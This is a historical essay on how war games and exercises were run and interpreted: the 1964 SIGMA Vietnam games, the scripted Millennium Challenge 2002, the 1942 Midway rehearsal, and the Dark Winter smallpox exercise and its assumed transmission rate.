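On 17 March the President ordered preparations to allow him to start bombing at 30 days' notice. The next day General Maxwell Taylor, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, invited the CIA to take part in SIGMA I-64. Helms (1964) replied for the agency in *Letter to Maxwell D. Taylor from Richard Helms* that John McCone, the CIA's director, expected to join Taylor on the "Blue Senior Policy Team", and assigned other officers to the other teams. McGeorge Bundy (1964), the national security adviser, also accepted in *Letter from McGeorge Bundy to Max March 23, 1964* and named an aide to the team playing China.

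The Joint War Games Agency's *SIGMA I-64 Final Report* (1964) describes a game that ran from 6 to 9 April with three teams of about 15 people. Blue played the United States and South Vietnam, Red played North Vietnam and the Viet Cong, and Yellow played China. Most players were lieutenant colonels to brigadier generals, or civilians of similar rank. According to the Hoover Institution panel discussion *To War or Not to War* (2024), each team read a scenario, decided what its government would do, and sent messages describing its military and political actions. A Control team of experts then judged the results, updated the scenario and asked for another move. SIGMA I-64 had two moves and used free adjudication, so the results depended on Control's opinion of how North Vietnam, China and the American public would react.

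Blue escalated against North Vietnam, which responded by sending more troops south, and South Vietnam's position, already bad, worsened. In the scenario, the North Vietnamese leader Ho Chi Minh flew to New York and showed the United Nations photographs, some of them faked, of civilians killed by American bombs. By the end, the United States could either greatly expand the war and risk a Chinese intervention like the one in Korea, or de-escalate and lose credibility.

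SIGMA II-64 followed in September, with only Blue and Red teams and more senior players. They included General Earle Wheeler, Taylor's successor as chairman; General Curtis LeMay, the head of the Air Force; Cyrus Vance, the deputy secretary of defense; and McGeorge Bundy. McCone accepted a place on the senior Blue team, according to a memo in the CIA's *Chairman, JCS, Letter of 1 August 1964* (1964). His former assistant told Ford that McCone "hated all war games" but attended a single session because he had learned that the other senior people would be there. American air strikes again failed to stop the North. Viet Cong attacks increased immediately after strikes in early April 1965 on the game's calendar, and the game ended in stalemate.

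In the game, the player acting as President sent Marines to South Vietnam on 26 February 1965, and real Marines landed on 8 March. Several of the players were also advising the real President, so the match may show only that they made the same choice twice, though admirers of the games often cite it as proof of foresight. It is little evidence that Control had judged North Vietnam correctly, and the warning about bombing depended on that judgment. Schneider herself says, in the Hoover Institution's *Games People Play* (2024), that a game that turned out right did not necessarily deserve to be believed.

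### What the games tested and what Johnson chose

Officials disagreed about whether to bomb and how. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara and other civilians leaned towards graduated pressure, meaning limited strikes that would signal worse to come. The Joint Chiefs wanted to hit hard and early. According to Mark Moyar, a historian on the Hoover Institution panel, the SIGMA games mostly examined graduated pressure.

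In November 1964, after the Viet Cong destroyed five American bombers at Bien Hoa, Johnson set up a working group under William Bundy, an assistant secretary of state and McGeorge's brother. According to Ford, the group was to recommend how, not whether, the United States should expand its part in the war. It offered three kinds of air action: reprisals, a "fast squeeze" of sudden, intensive bombing, and a "slow squeeze" of gradually heavier strikes. In February 1965 the Viet Cong killed eight Americans at Pleiku, and within weeks the United States was bombing the North in a campaign much like the slow squeeze. The Marines landed in March, and by July, when he committed the country to a large ground war, Johnson had chosen the approach that had failed in both games.

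The Joint Chiefs, who sponsored the games, urged Johnson in June 1964 to destroy North Vietnam's will and capability to support the insurgents. Their own agency had just run a game in which escalation failed, even though the Blue team included what Ford calls "true believers" in air power. A game's result can therefore contradict its sponsor's position even when some of the players share that position. But this result was only partly unwelcome, because the Chiefs already thought gradual bombing was a mistake.

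No one reversed the SIGMA results during play, unlike in Japan's 1942 rehearsal for Midway and the American exercise Millennium Challenge 2002. If bias kept the SIGMA results from having an effect, it did so after the games, when officials interpreted them.

### Who heard the results

Ford found one significant high-level reaction to the April game. A few weeks later, Under Secretary of State George Ball asked Secretary of State Dean Rusk why the government was considering air strikes when a recent game had "demonstrated the ineffectiveness of such a tactic". Rusk apparently did not answer. Senior officials held repeated conferences that spring on carrying the war to the North, but Ford found no reference to the game in any of them.

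Schneider and Ganz found that the final reports reached members of the cabinet and that people used evidence from the games in discussions at the State Department and the National Security Council, but they found no evidence that the results got past McNamara to the President. The Los Angeles Times' *1964 U.S. War Game an Accurate Forecast of Failure in Vietnam* (1985) reports that Robert Johnson thought the President had probably read them. But the article treats the game as part of Robert Johnson's study, which Ford dates to the weeks before the April game, so the remark may refer to the study. Ford found no sign that the study reached the highest level of government either.

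The President may never have heard the results, but Wheeler, LeMay, Vance and McGeorge Bundy had watched the September game. A briefing might not have changed Johnson's mind. On 30 December he told his ambassador in Saigon that he had never felt "this war will be won from the air", and concluded that he needed more troops on the ground. Moyar believes that Johnson expected a long and bloody war but thought that losing South Vietnam would be worse, because other Asian countries would then fall to communism. If Moyar is right, Johnson went to war even though he accepted much of what the games suggested.

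Officials also had expert advice that conflicted with the game's results. In October 1964, a few weeks after the second game, the intelligence agencies issued a formal estimate that North Vietnam would probably respond to gradually increasing air attacks by suspending its attacks in the South for a time and renewing the insurgency later. The State Department's intelligence bureau dissented, expecting more attacks, and Ford thinks events soon proved it right. But an official comparing the game with the estimate that autumn would not have had a clear warning.

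William Bundy's working group offers better evidence of selective reporting. Its intelligence panel judged that bombing would probably not lead North Vietnam to reduce its war effort. Ford records that Rusk, McNamara and William Bundy did not mention these doubts when they reported to Johnson on 19 November. The group's final report two days later contained no sign of dissent. Nobody has found a comparable record for the SIGMA results.

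It is harder to explain why senior people kept playing. William Bundy later described the planning of spring 1964 as an "emotional safety valve" for people who might otherwise have pressed the President to act. Schneider suspects that the games served the same purpose by making the Joint Chiefs feel consulted. This is possible, but Bundy was talking about planning in general, and the Chiefs' own agency ran the games.

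Timing alone explains why the 1965 game did not influence Johnson's decision on the ground war. The Joint War Games Agency's *SIGMA II-65 Final Report* (1965) covers a game for middle-ranking players that ran from 26 to 30 July. Johnson had held his decisive meetings on 21 and 22 July, and he announced the decision on the 28th, while the teams were still playing. The organisers had planned to brief senior officials for a few hours, but the officials gave them 30 minutes. The game's director complained about this in three paragraphs of the report.

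### Objections to the games

LeMay said the games did not give "sufficient weight to airpower". McNamara thought they gave too much weight to human emotions and too little to rational calculations of damage, and McGeorge Bundy found the results too pessimistic. Other players disputed Control's rulings on what the American public would tolerate. Schneider points out in the Hoover Institution interview that those rulings were best guesses about things nobody could model.

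These objections had some force in 1964, even though the war went badly. Gradual bombing would be expected to fail if no bombing could work, and also if only heavy bombing could, so its failure in a game could not show which view was right. That failure should have worried McNamara far more than LeMay. Schneider and Ganz also quote the director of a 1964 game, who wrote that North Vietnam could probably absorb any punishment that South Vietnam could then deliver by air and commando raids. That judgement concerned South Vietnam's air force, which was much weaker than the American one.

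The September game does not settle the matter, even though different players reached a similar result. The same agency ran both games, and both relied on experts' opinions of how much North Vietnam could endure, so the two games may have shared a mistake. Schneider adds that some of the Red players had commissioned or heard a study by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, that found the Viet Cong highly motivated, and that the study also influenced Control. The study can't explain the April result, because RAND's team did not brief the Pentagon until after the naval clash in the Gulf of Tonkin that August.

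Ford and a CIA colleague, who had both played in April, objected from the opposite side. They wrote to McCone that the game had seriously underestimated hostile opinion in Congress, among the public and abroad. They also argued that attacking the North could not be a cure-all because the Viet Cong drew most of their strength from within South Vietnam.

LeMay thought the game undervalued bombing, and the CIA officers thought it undervalued the case against escalation. Correcting the fault each had found would have favoured the view they already held. This could reflect confirmation bias, or simply that an airman knows most about air power and an intelligence officer knows most about insurgents. To distinguish these explanations, one would have had to ask every player, before the first move, what result would change their mind.

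### Whether anyone changed position

Schneider and Ganz name Ball and McCone as two people whose confidence in bombing fell because of the games. Ball certainly used the April result in his arguments. In October he also wrote a long critique of the President's whole course in Vietnam, but according to Ford, the study he cited in it was Robert Johnson's. Ball may already have been a sceptic who found the game useful.

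McCone's record is hard to reconcile with the claim. On 3 March 1964, a month before the first game, he wrote that bombing the North "would not win the war in South Vietnam" if the South's politics kept deteriorating. On 18 May, about six weeks after the game, he joined McNamara and William Bundy in telling the President that there was at least an even chance that South Vietnam and Laos would be beyond saving by the end of the year unless the United States acted against the North. A week later he urged that any attack "go in hard" and argued that air power could make ground troops unnecessary. He may have learned from the game that half measures fail, but the worsening news from Saigon would explain the change equally well.

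Robert Myers of the CIA, one of the less senior players, left the September game convinced that bombing would have little effect and that even five American divisions "would not materially change the situation". He asked how the United States was supposed to win such a war. In February 1965 a deputy assistant secretary of state, who Schneider thinks had also played that September, warned William Bundy that North Vietnam was unlikely to give in for fear of more bombing. Neither document shows what its author believed before playing. McGeorge Bundy, who had more influence with the President, recommended retaliation against the North as soon as the Viet Cong attacked Pleiku.

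### Withdrawal and neutralisation

The series explored withdrawal less seriously than escalation. The agency designed SIGMA I-64 to test America's proposed strategies in an escalating conflict, which did not include withdrawal. Ford reports that early in 1964 the administration had ruled out any planning for withdrawal. When President de Gaulle of France proposed making Vietnam neutral, the White House asked Canada to tell Ho Chi Minh that the United States was ready to extend the war to North Vietnam. In June a senior CIA analyst suggested that a settlement based on neutralisation might emerge, and the suggestion caused a row when the press obtained it in August.

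De-escalation came up in the April game only as one of the two poor choices left at the end. The players judged that the United States could lose a great deal of prestige by de-escalating. They had used their two moves to explore escalation and had no comparable experience of pulling back.

This gap may have mattered more than any dispute over air power. The case for fighting rested on the belief that most of Southeast Asia would fall if South Vietnam did. The National Security Council wrote that belief into policy in March 1964. The CIA's Board of National Estimates had no chance to comment until June, when it replied that the rest of the region, with the possible exception of Cambodia, would probably not fall quickly. The 1964 games tested whether escalation would work but did not test this belief. An official who held it could accept every result and still conclude that the United States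 had to fight, especially because Robert Johnson's committee had no better strategy to offer. According to the Los Angeles Times, Robert Johnson explained that policymakers felt they had no alternative because they expected a negotiated settlement to lead to an early communist takeover.

The series turned to negotiation in 1966 and 1967. The *SIGMA I-66 Final Report* (1966) covers a senior-level game that September, in which North Vietnam, weakened by famine, agreed to scale down the war. Even then, Blue and Control argued over when and how bombing might bring the North to a truce.

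## Millennium Challenge 2002 and the Midway rehearsal of 1942

Officials who disliked the SIGMA results did not interfere with the games. But in Millennium Challenge 2002, the largest joint experiment the American armed forces had held, the organisers changed a result during play and later took over the opposing force. The news report *Ex General Says Wargames Were Rigged* (2002) quotes an e-mail to colleagues in which Paul Van Riper, the retired Marine general who commanded that force, complained that the exercise was "almost entirely scripted". Two men who worked on its red teams write in War on the Rocks' *Six Rules for Wargaming* that they and other teachers have long used it as an example of how not to run a war game.

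Much of Van Riper's charge holds up, but popular accounts treat two of the organisers' decisions as one. Restarting the game after Blue lost its fleet is much easier to defend than later constraining Red while still drawing conclusions about the ideas under test.

### What the command wanted to test

US Joint Forces Command, whose task was to develop new ways for the services to fight together, ran the game from 24 July to 15 August 2002. Congress had ordered it and required live forces as well as simulation. Myers (2002), an analyst at the command, reports in *Millennium Challenge 2002* that the game cost $250 million and involved about 13,500 personnel at 25 locations, with 42 linked computer models.

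The main idea under test was "rapid decisive operations", a way of ending a conflict quickly and at little cost. It relied on three supporting concepts:

- A standing joint force headquarters was a permanent staff of 50 to 60 people who could start planning before a crisis broke out.
- An operational net assessment was a shared analysis of the enemy's political, economic and military systems, meant to predict the effects of each possible action.
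- Effects-based operations would use those predictions to change the enemy's behaviour, through diplomacy, economic pressure and information as well as force.

The hypothesis was that an American force of 2007 with all three could carry out rapid decisive operations against a determined enemy of the same year. A game can test this only if the enemy is free to win. General William Kernan, the head of the command, seemed to agree. He told reporters on 18 July, "This is free play," and said the opposing force could win, according to an Army Times article reproduced in Fabius Maximus' *Recommended reading* (2008).

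The command's analysis plan left less room for finding that the concept had failed. In *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002*, a secret memorandum written as the game was ending, Van Riper (2002) quotes the plan's definition of success as "validation, refinement, modification, and/or revision" of the concept, which does not include rejection. The Pentagon declassified part of the memorandum in 2024, eleven years after a researcher asked for it, according to the National Security Archive (2024).

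### The opening attack and the restart

Van Riper played a rogue general in a Middle Eastern country in 2007. The general controlled the south and was nominally under a weak national government. Van Riper had planned to harass the American deployment before play began, with mines and with missiles fired from merchant ships. The control group, which ran the game and ruled on results, did not allow it. This spared Blue some early losses, but it also meant Blue's ships were already in the Gulf, within Red's reach, on the first day.

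Blue sent Red a list of demands with a deadline of 27 July. Van Riper's general had tried twice to open talks and failed. On 26 July about two-thirds of the aircraft he planned to use flew a rehearsal over land, and Blue did not react. When a second group of amphibious ships came through the straits early the next morning, he decided to strike first, with ships, aircraft and missiles together. To keep Blue from listening in, Red sent its most sensitive messages by courier and used flashing lights from control towers instead of radio. Blue lost its battle group in ten minutes, according to the National Security Archive.

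In the best-known version, which a reader of Fabius Maximus quotes from the Guardian, small boats and light aircraft rammed Blue's ships in suicide attacks, missiles sank the carrier, and 16 ships were sunk. But Van Riper wrote that the small boats and the fishing fleet had "minimal effects". A reporter who questioned Kernan that September said Van Riper had attributed most of the naval losses to cruise missiles.

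The control group then ruled that Red had destroyed only four ships, none of them a major warship or an amphibious ship. A retired navy officer with 30 years' experience of surface warfare had judged the damage far worse, and the control group restored to full operation several ships he had ruled out of action. Van Riper called its count "re-engineered" because the control group had based it on the minimum number of ships Blue needed to carry on.

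General Peter Pace, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, gave the simplest defence of refloating the ships. If Red killed him on the first day, he said, he could sit idle for the next 13 days, or come back to life and provide 13 more days of experiment. *How MC 02 played out from USJFCOM's perspective* (2006), a long commentary otherwise sympathetic to Van Riper, quotes and accepts this argument. The reporter who asked Kernan about the sinking accepted it too, having heard that refloating ships was normal in war games. Thousands of troops were also waiting to take part in landings and airborne assaults, and the services could spare the transport aircraft for only 36 hours because of operations elsewhere, including Afghanistan. A game can resume after a disaster without misleading anyone, as long as the disaster is still recorded as one of the game's results.

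The command also argued that the disaster was partly artificial. Kernan and Cash (2002), in *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned*, gave reporters two reasons. First, the real amphibious ships taking part had to stay in training lanes near the American coast, and the simulation moved the imaginary fleet to match. This put Blue's ships close to the enemy shore, when the navy would normally have kept them over the horizon. Second, the ships' automatic defences had begun firing at simulated airliners and merchant ships, so the controllers had switched the defences off.

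Van Riper's memorandum describes a related fault in the models, which kept some of Blue's missiles from shooting down missiles launched from aircraft. The retired navy officer redid his estimate without the hits from air-launched missiles, which saved only one ship, the cruiser *Antietam*. The correction does not account for the fleet's position or all of its missing defences, so the sinking is still poor evidence of how a real fleet would have fared.

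It is better evidence about the operational net assessment. Major General Dean Cash, who directed the experiment's concepts, said that this tool was supposed to let Blue "see all, know all" and that it had "obviously" failed. He had watched both sides and knew that the attack was coming, but Blue's staff had no idea. Yet Blue had noted signs in its own 15 July summary that Red was training to hit an important American ship with many weapons at once.

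### The limits on Red

From the start, the rules barred Red from beginning any significant attack between nine at night and nine in the morning, because the control group did not have enough staff to run the game around the clock. By 29 July, after two revisions to the rules, Red still could not start a fight on land at night, but Blue could. Blue also fired 67 more ship-launched interceptors than it could have had, even if the first 50 of the type had arrived a year early.

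After the restart the limits became much tighter. Van Riper recorded these changes among others:

| Date | What the controllers did | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| 29 July | The exercise director began giving orders to Red's forces in place of Van Riper | Blue had not prepared the way for its landings, and live events had to go ahead |
| 29 July to 3 August | They refused Red's requests to use chemical weapons, and Blue's senior mentor took control of where the weapons were | Their use did not suit the character of the Red general; later, Blue's response would have required a higher level of secrecy |
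| 5 August | They had Red's troops surrender on two of four disputed islands | Blue could not gather enough force to attack all four |
| 5 to 9 August | They scripted the Red general's location each day until Blue killed him | Blue's sensors could not find him in the simulation |

The new orders included a message to Red's units on 29 July, instructing the air defences to switch on their radars and "absorb expected BLUE strikes", which would open a corridor for the landings. If Blue's strikes did not do enough damage, the controllers would turn the remaining defences off.

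Van Riper found out that morning that his chief of staff, George Utter, was giving Red's staff instructions that differed from his own. Utter worked full-time for the command, and the exercise director, Brigadier General Jim Smith, was his boss in real life. Van Riper told the Army Times that he stepped down so that Utter would not have to choose between him and Smith.

Kernan again cited the schedule in his defence. If Red had contaminated a landing area with a lasting chemical, he said, a real commander would have waited or landed somewhere else. Blue could do neither, because it had only certain training areas, about 17 days in all, and 36 hours with the aircraft. Kernan regretted using the words "free play". Nextgov (2002) reports that Pace drew a similar distinction between an exercise, which is more like free play, and an experiment, which the organisers can adjust to see what happens.

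This is a good reason for scripting the landings. Without scripting, the troops would have lost their training, and the command would have learned nothing about moving and directing them. However, it doesn't explain why the controllers also scripted the surrender of islands and the death of the enemy general, which Van Riper doesn't connect with any live event. Whatever the reason for scripting, once the organisers have decided that a landing will succeed, its success is no longer evidence that the method behind it works.

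### What the command concluded

Kernan's own conclusions were fairly cautious. He put forward for approval only two of the four concepts the command had concentrated on, the standing headquarters and a group for coordinating with civilian agencies. Both concern how Americans organise themselves, so a scripted enemy does not necessarily spoil the test. The army corps that led Blue had taken over the job with less than two weeks' notice, and Kernan said the standing headquarters enabled it to do in days what usually took weeks or months. The other two concepts, effects-based operations and the operational net assessment, most needed testing against an enemy who could think for himself, and Kernan held them back for more work.

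Others claimed more. Myers wrote that most participants judged the game a success in determining whether the force could conduct rapid decisive operations in that decade. He conceded that the force could not yet do so on the scale desired, but he called for immediate investment in a prototype command system that would incorporate the "evolving concepts" of net assessment and effects-based operations, the two that Kernan had held back. The magazine of AFCEA, a military communications association, said that the game had "tested and validated" new concepts.

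In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Expeditionary Test*, the general in charge of Blue's air forces says that stealth aircraft managed to "kick down the door" of the enemy's air defences so that other forces could follow. But the controllers had ordered the enemy to reveal those defences and let them be hit, so the game could not show whether the stealth aircraft would have succeeded without that order.

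Blue's plan for a special forces raid is perhaps the clearest case of overreach. At a review on 1 August, Blue's commander praised it as a sign that the net assessment could help a small force do the work of a large one. Van Riper wrote that Blue's staff had received the information for the raid directly from the control group rather than from the assessment's database. Staff later "reversed-engineered" the plan to connect it with the database. In September, Cash told reporters that the net assessment had persuaded a commander to go after two individuals instead of launching a large conventional attack, and that the commander had stressed this at a review. Cash seems to have meant the same plan. If so, the command was crediting the tool with a success it had not produced.

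U.S. Joint Forces Command's *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report* called the game "the most extensive and realistic assessment of our concepts to date". It also acknowledged that the controllers had gradually limited Red's free play until "the end state was scripted", and that this scripting ensured Blue's victory. The game could still have been more extensive and realistic than earlier experiments, but a victory that the controllers arranged cannot support the hypothesis that Blue would beat a determined enemy. According to a Washington Post article reprinted in The Spokesman-Review, the report described the loss of the carrier group as only "moderately unsuccessful".

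### Whether the people involved were biased

Van Riper was not a neutral witness. In a comment on the Fabius Maximus post, a former member of the command's experimental staff recalled that Van Riper had often picked apart the command's concept papers, and that the command had wrongly quoted him in support of an experiment in 2001. Two other comments accuse him of cheating, for example by putting missiles on boats too small to carry them, but offer no documents. He wrote that the standard of proof for Red's equipment "appeared high".

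There are good reasons to trust his memorandum on the main point. The command's final report also states that the ending was scripted. He called several of his own complaints minor, including one about simulated news coverage that leaned heavily towards Blue. He also acknowledged that the game might have helped to develop some procedures, and concluded only that it could not count as a test of the concepts.

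The evidence of a constrained design is strong, but it is harder to show that anyone's judgement was biased. Blue's staff overlooked the rehearsal flight and the warning in their own files, as people might if they were sure their new tools would alert them. But Cash said he had required the staff to use those tools without changing the old planning methods around them, which could have produced the same failure. Nobody recorded what the staff expected before the attack, so the two explanations are hard to tell apart.

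The controllers provide a slightly better example. They assumed that once Blue had destroyed Red's main communications, Red would turn to mobile and satellite phones, which Blue could intercept. Van Riper called this "an ingrained belief" and wrote that changing it took detailed briefings on Red's methods.

The sponsors also remained confident in their concepts. Kernan said that the command had "a high degree of confidence" in them before the exercise, and afterwards he still expected effects-based operations to become the country's way of fighting. Cash expected the kind of intelligence tool that had just failed to have "extraordinary value" within five years. Both men blamed immature technology. They may have been right, but the same explanation could be used to excuse almost any failure, and neither said what result would have led him to give up a concept. Cash did say, however, that he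 works hard to make concepts fail and that some do.

The scripting can be explained without bias. A controller who had to get real aircraft to a landing zone within 36 hours would probably have given the same orders about air defences whatever he thought of effects-based operations. The sponsor's preferences are more likely to have influenced the claims that followed.

### The Midway rehearsal

The most famous reversal of an umpire's ruling is supposed to have happened in May 1942, when the Japanese navy rehearsed its attack on the American base at Midway. According to the Naval War College Museum's *You Sank My Aircraft Carrier!* (2021), Admiral Yamamoto, commander of the Combined Fleet, held the war game aboard the battleship *Yamato* from 1 to 4 May. His chief of staff, Rear Admiral Ugaki, ran it and served as chief umpire.

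During the game, the player commanding the American forces sent bombers from Midway against the Japanese carriers. An umpire rolled dice and announced nine hits, enough to sink two carriers, *Akagi* and *Kaga*. Ugaki thought this absurd and cut the number to three, which kept *Akagi* afloat. *Kaga* still counted as sunk, but it reappeared in the next game, which covered later operations against New Caledonia and Fiji. A month later, in the real battle, American aircraft destroyed both ships and the two other Japanese carriers there.

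Retellings have exaggerated the story. *More Midway and the Fixed Wargame Hypothesis* (2011) quotes a version from 2000 in which the war-gaming professor Matthew Caffrey wrote that Ugaki reversed the loss of both carriers. In the Naval History and Heritage Command's *H-006-1*, the officer playing the Americans did exactly what Admiral Nimitz later did, and the umpire ruled it "impossible". The museum, however, describes an attack by land-based bombers, whereas Nimitz had carriers waiting in ambush.

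No records of the game survive, and the only participant known to have described the incident is Fuchida Mitsuo, who led the air attack on Pearl Harbor and commanded *Akagi*'s air group at the time of the game. He published his account in 1951, in a book he co-wrote for Japanese readers who had lost faith in their wartime leaders. He also made a much more serious accusation than that of one disputed dice roll, writing that Ugaki "frequently intervened" to overrule the umpires and that every operation in the game went off without the slightest difficulty.

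Historians have caught Fuchida in several errors. He claimed that the Japanese carriers were within minutes of launching an attack when the American dive bombers arrived. According to the website Wargame Space, Jonathan Parshall and Anthony Tully disproved this in their 2005 history of the battle, *Shattered Sword*. Flight logs show that the carriers were launching and landing fighters until 10:10, which left no time to bring the attack aircraft up on deck before the bombs fell at about 10:20. One Japanese respondent to their enquiries said that Fuchida's book contained "transparent lies". Fuchida also falsely claimed to have attended Japan's surrender aboard the USS *Missouri*.

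None of these errors concerns the war game, so they weaken Fuchida's story without refuting it. Parshall and Tully call the game "four days of scripted silliness", but their judgment probably draws heavily on Fuchida, whose account of the battle they distrust. He attended the game and may have described it more reliably than the defeat, which he wanted to explain, but he also had a reason to make headquarters look foolish.

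Even if the account is true, Ugaki's ruling may have been correct. In the real battle, B-17 bombers from Midway found the Japanese carriers, dropped dozens of bombs from high altitude and hit nothing. Ugaki's reduced figure still allowed three hits. Dive bombers, which attack very differently, destroyed the carriers. The Naval War College Museum concludes that the decision was sound, given what high-level bombing could do against moving ships.

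Caffrey accepts this point but thinks Ugaki missed a larger one. Even if nine hits were unlikely, the result should have made the planners ask what would happen if the Americans struck first. *More Midway and the Fixed Wargame Hypothesis* replies that the planners did ask. After the games, Vice Admiral Nagumo, the carrier commander, received orders to keep half of his torpedo bombers armed to attack ships, in case American carriers appeared unexpectedly. If so, the rehearsal changed the plan, but not enough.

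The return of *Kaga* is even easier to defend. A reader commenting on the same post relays the historian Alan Zimm's argument that the next game was meant to work through operations against New Caledonia and Fiji, and there was no point in playing them without the ships they required. Pace defended the restart of Millennium Challenge in much the same way. Neither defence justifies assuming that the ships would survive a real battle. After Japan lost four carriers at Midway, it postponed the South Pacific operations and later cancelled them.

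Ugaki's position gives better grounds for criticism than his treatment of the dice. He was chief of staff to the admiral whose plan was being rehearsed, and he made the final decision on whether it worked. Officers who doubted the plan had little reason to trust his rulings, even when he was right.

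## Dark Winter and British influenza exercises

The controllers of Millennium Challenge had to intervene during play to get the ending they needed. The designers of an epidemic exercise can determine the ending beforehand by choosing how fast the disease spreads. Dark Winter, an American smallpox exercise held in June 2001, assumed that every infected person would infect ten others, and the epidemic spread faster than the players could contain it. British planners made a different assumption, that the next pandemic would be influenza. They rehearsed for it in 2007 and again in 2016, although another exercise in 2016 dealt with a coronavirus.

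### Who organised Dark Winter

According to the Center for Health Security's *Dark Winter* page, four organisations outside the government hosted Dark Winter at Andrews Air Force Base, near Washington: the Johns Hopkins Center for Civilian Biodefense Studies, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS, a Washington think tank), the ANSER Institute for Homeland Security, and a terrorism-prevention institute in Oklahoma City.

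The organisers already believed that the United States was badly unprepared for a biological attack. Donald Henderson, who had directed the campaign that eradicated smallpox and founded the Johns Hopkins centre in 1998, had been making that case with his colleague Tara O'Toole and others. In *Unprepared*, Lakoff describes how such advocates struggled to persuade security officials, who were not used to thinking of disease as a weapon and had never seen a mass biological attack. Henderson thought an attack was unlikely but would be catastrophic. The designers said openly that they wanted "to increase awareness of the scope and character of the threat" and to prompt action.

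Organisations may reasonably use an exercise to teach officials about a danger. But the officials then learn what the designers already believed, which isn't new evidence that the designers are right.

Twelve current and former senior officials played the National Security Council. Sam Nunn, a former senator who chaired the CSIS board of trustees, played the President, and James Woolsey, who also had long ties to CSIS, played the director of the CIA. Governor Frank Keating of Oklahoma played himself. Lakoff reports that the designers chose people whose conclusions current officials would find credible, and that more than a hundred observers, including journalists, watched.

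No team played the terrorists, so the only opponent was the disease, and the organisers controlled what the players knew about it. O'Toole played the chair of the committee that briefed the council on the epidemic and offered it policy options. Her colleague Thomas Inglesby gave the briefing on smallpox.

### Three meetings of the council

The exercise had three turns, each a meeting of the council. The Johns Hopkins Center for Civilian Biodefense's script, *Dark Winter* (2001), contains the briefings, memos and news summaries that the organisers gave the players, but not the text of the video news clips or what the players said. CIDRAP News' *In simulated smallpox attack, vaccine shortage crippled national response* (2002) reports the players' decisions, summarising the organisers' own published account.

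In the scenario, the first meeting took place on 9 December 2002. The council had met to discuss Iraqi troops near the Kuwaiti border, but learned that Oklahoma City had 20 confirmed cases of smallpox, with 30 more suspected there and in Georgia and Pennsylvania. The players did not know that terrorists had infected 3,000 people in three shopping malls. The players had 12 million doses of vaccine. O'Toole's committee offered three ways of using them, and estimated that the most sparing would leave 8.9 million doses, before counting any new contacts or newly affected states. The players chose a version of this option, known as ring vaccination. Health workers would vaccinate the patients' contacts, along with medical and public safety staff in the affected states. The players also set some doses aside for the armed forces.

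When the council met again, on 15 December, it heard of 2,000 cases in 15 states and 300 deaths. Only 1.25 million doses of vaccine remained. According to the script, political pressure had led the government, as cases rose, to send 1 million doses to each of the first three states and 500,000 to each of 12 others. Those 9 million doses, together with 1.75 million for the armed forces and the National Guard, account for all 10.75 million used.

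So the controllers had used most of the vaccine between the first and second turns, on a campaign much broader than ring vaccination. A real government might well give in to frightened governors, but the players never had the chance to refuse. The shortage that dominated the rest of the exercise resulted from the controllers' decision.

They responded by ordering a crash programme to produce vaccine and accepting doses from Russia. By the third meeting, on 22 December, the vaccine had run out, and no more was due for at least four weeks. There were 16,000 cases in 25 states and 1,000 deaths. O'Toole then showed a projection of 30,000 cases by 3 January, 300,000 by 20 January and 3 million by 6 February, with a third of patients dying. The exercise ended soon afterwards, with anonymous letters threatening more attacks unless American forces left Saudi Arabia and the Persian Gulf.

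Lakoff writes that no decision open to the players could have averted disaster. If so, Dark Winter would have ended in disaster even with unbiased players, and it could not test whether a good response would have worked. It could still show how officials behave when a response is failing and where they disagree about who is in charge.

### The choice of ten

Two accounts of how the designers chose ten infections per case are hard to reconcile, though both begin with 34 European outbreaks between 1958 and 1973. In Lakoff's account, the designers used a 1972 outbreak in Yugoslavia as their model because its rate of spread would produce a cascading crisis, not because that rate was the most likely. Duffy (2003), a magazine retelling sympathetic to the exercise, describes a more careful procedure. The designers selected the 24 outbreaks that happened in winter, when smallpox spreads best, and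 then the six that most resembled an attack on the United States. In those six, the number of people infected in the next generation ranged from 10 to 19, so the designers regarded ten as conservative.

Ten is conservative compared with those six outbreaks. Whether it is conservative in general depends on how the designers judged resemblance, which Duffy does not explain. If they counted slow diagnosis as a point of resemblance, they would have ended up with the outbreaks that spread fastest. At the first meeting, the players saw a slide with an even higher historical figure of 13 to 20 people infected by a single case.

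Most published estimates are lower. The most thorough review, *Transmission patterns of smallpox* (Bhatnagar, Stoto and colleagues, 2006), examined 51 outbreaks in Europe and North America after 1945. For each outbreak, the researchers divided the number of people infected in the first round of spread by the number of original cases. The median ratio was 2, and about half the outbreaks had a ratio of 1 or less, though ratios ranged from 0 to 38. Most outbreaks involved fewer than five people. The National Academies also note that a patient seldom infected as many as five others, even in winter and spring.

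Raymond Gani and Steve Leach, two British government scientists, published a higher estimate six months after the exercise. According to CIDRAP News' *Early in a smallpox outbreak, each patient could infect 10 to 12* (2001), they expected 4 to 6 infections per case in a modern industrial country, and possibly 10 to 12 for a short time before doctors recognised the disease and hospitals took precautions. They thought that estimates of around 2 were too low because they ignored existing immunity, and that estimates of 10 to 20 were too high because they came from unusual outbreaks.

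Most people in Bhatnagar's outbreaks had been vaccinated as children, whereas the United States had stopped routine vaccination in 1972, so a median of 2 from post-war Europe is probably too low for an American city in 2002. But the Yugoslav outbreak was a doubtful guide to American shopping malls. *Dark Winter and the spring of 1972* (2006) points out that it mainly affected poor Kosovan Albanian communities with little access to public health services, which made it harder to control. The designers used the outbreak's epidemiology but left out those conditions.

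The timing of recognition seems to matter more than any average. In Bhatnagar's review, the median was 5 when doctors failed to identify the first case and 1 when they identified it. In outbreaks centred on hospitals, it was 15 and 3. O'Toole's projection multiplied by ten in every round of infection. American doctors in 2001 had never seen smallpox, so ten is a defensible guess for the first round, when nobody is looking for the disease. It is much harder to defend for the third, after weeks of headlines, closed schools and millions of vaccinations.

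### What the number does to the epidemic

In this calculation, the attack infects 3,000 people, and each case infects the same number of others in each of three further generations. The last column uses the script's figure of 100 contacts for each case, all of whom would need vaccine under a ring strategy.

| Infected by each case | Second generation | Third generation | Fourth generation | Total cases | Contacts |
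|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30,000 | 300,000 | 3,000,000 | 3,333,000 | 333 million |
| 5 | 15,000 | 75,000 | 375,000 | 468,000 | 46.8 million |
| 3 | 9,000 | 27,000 | 81,000 | 120,000 | 12 million |
| 2 | 6,000 | 12,000 | 24,000 | 45,000 | 4.5 million |

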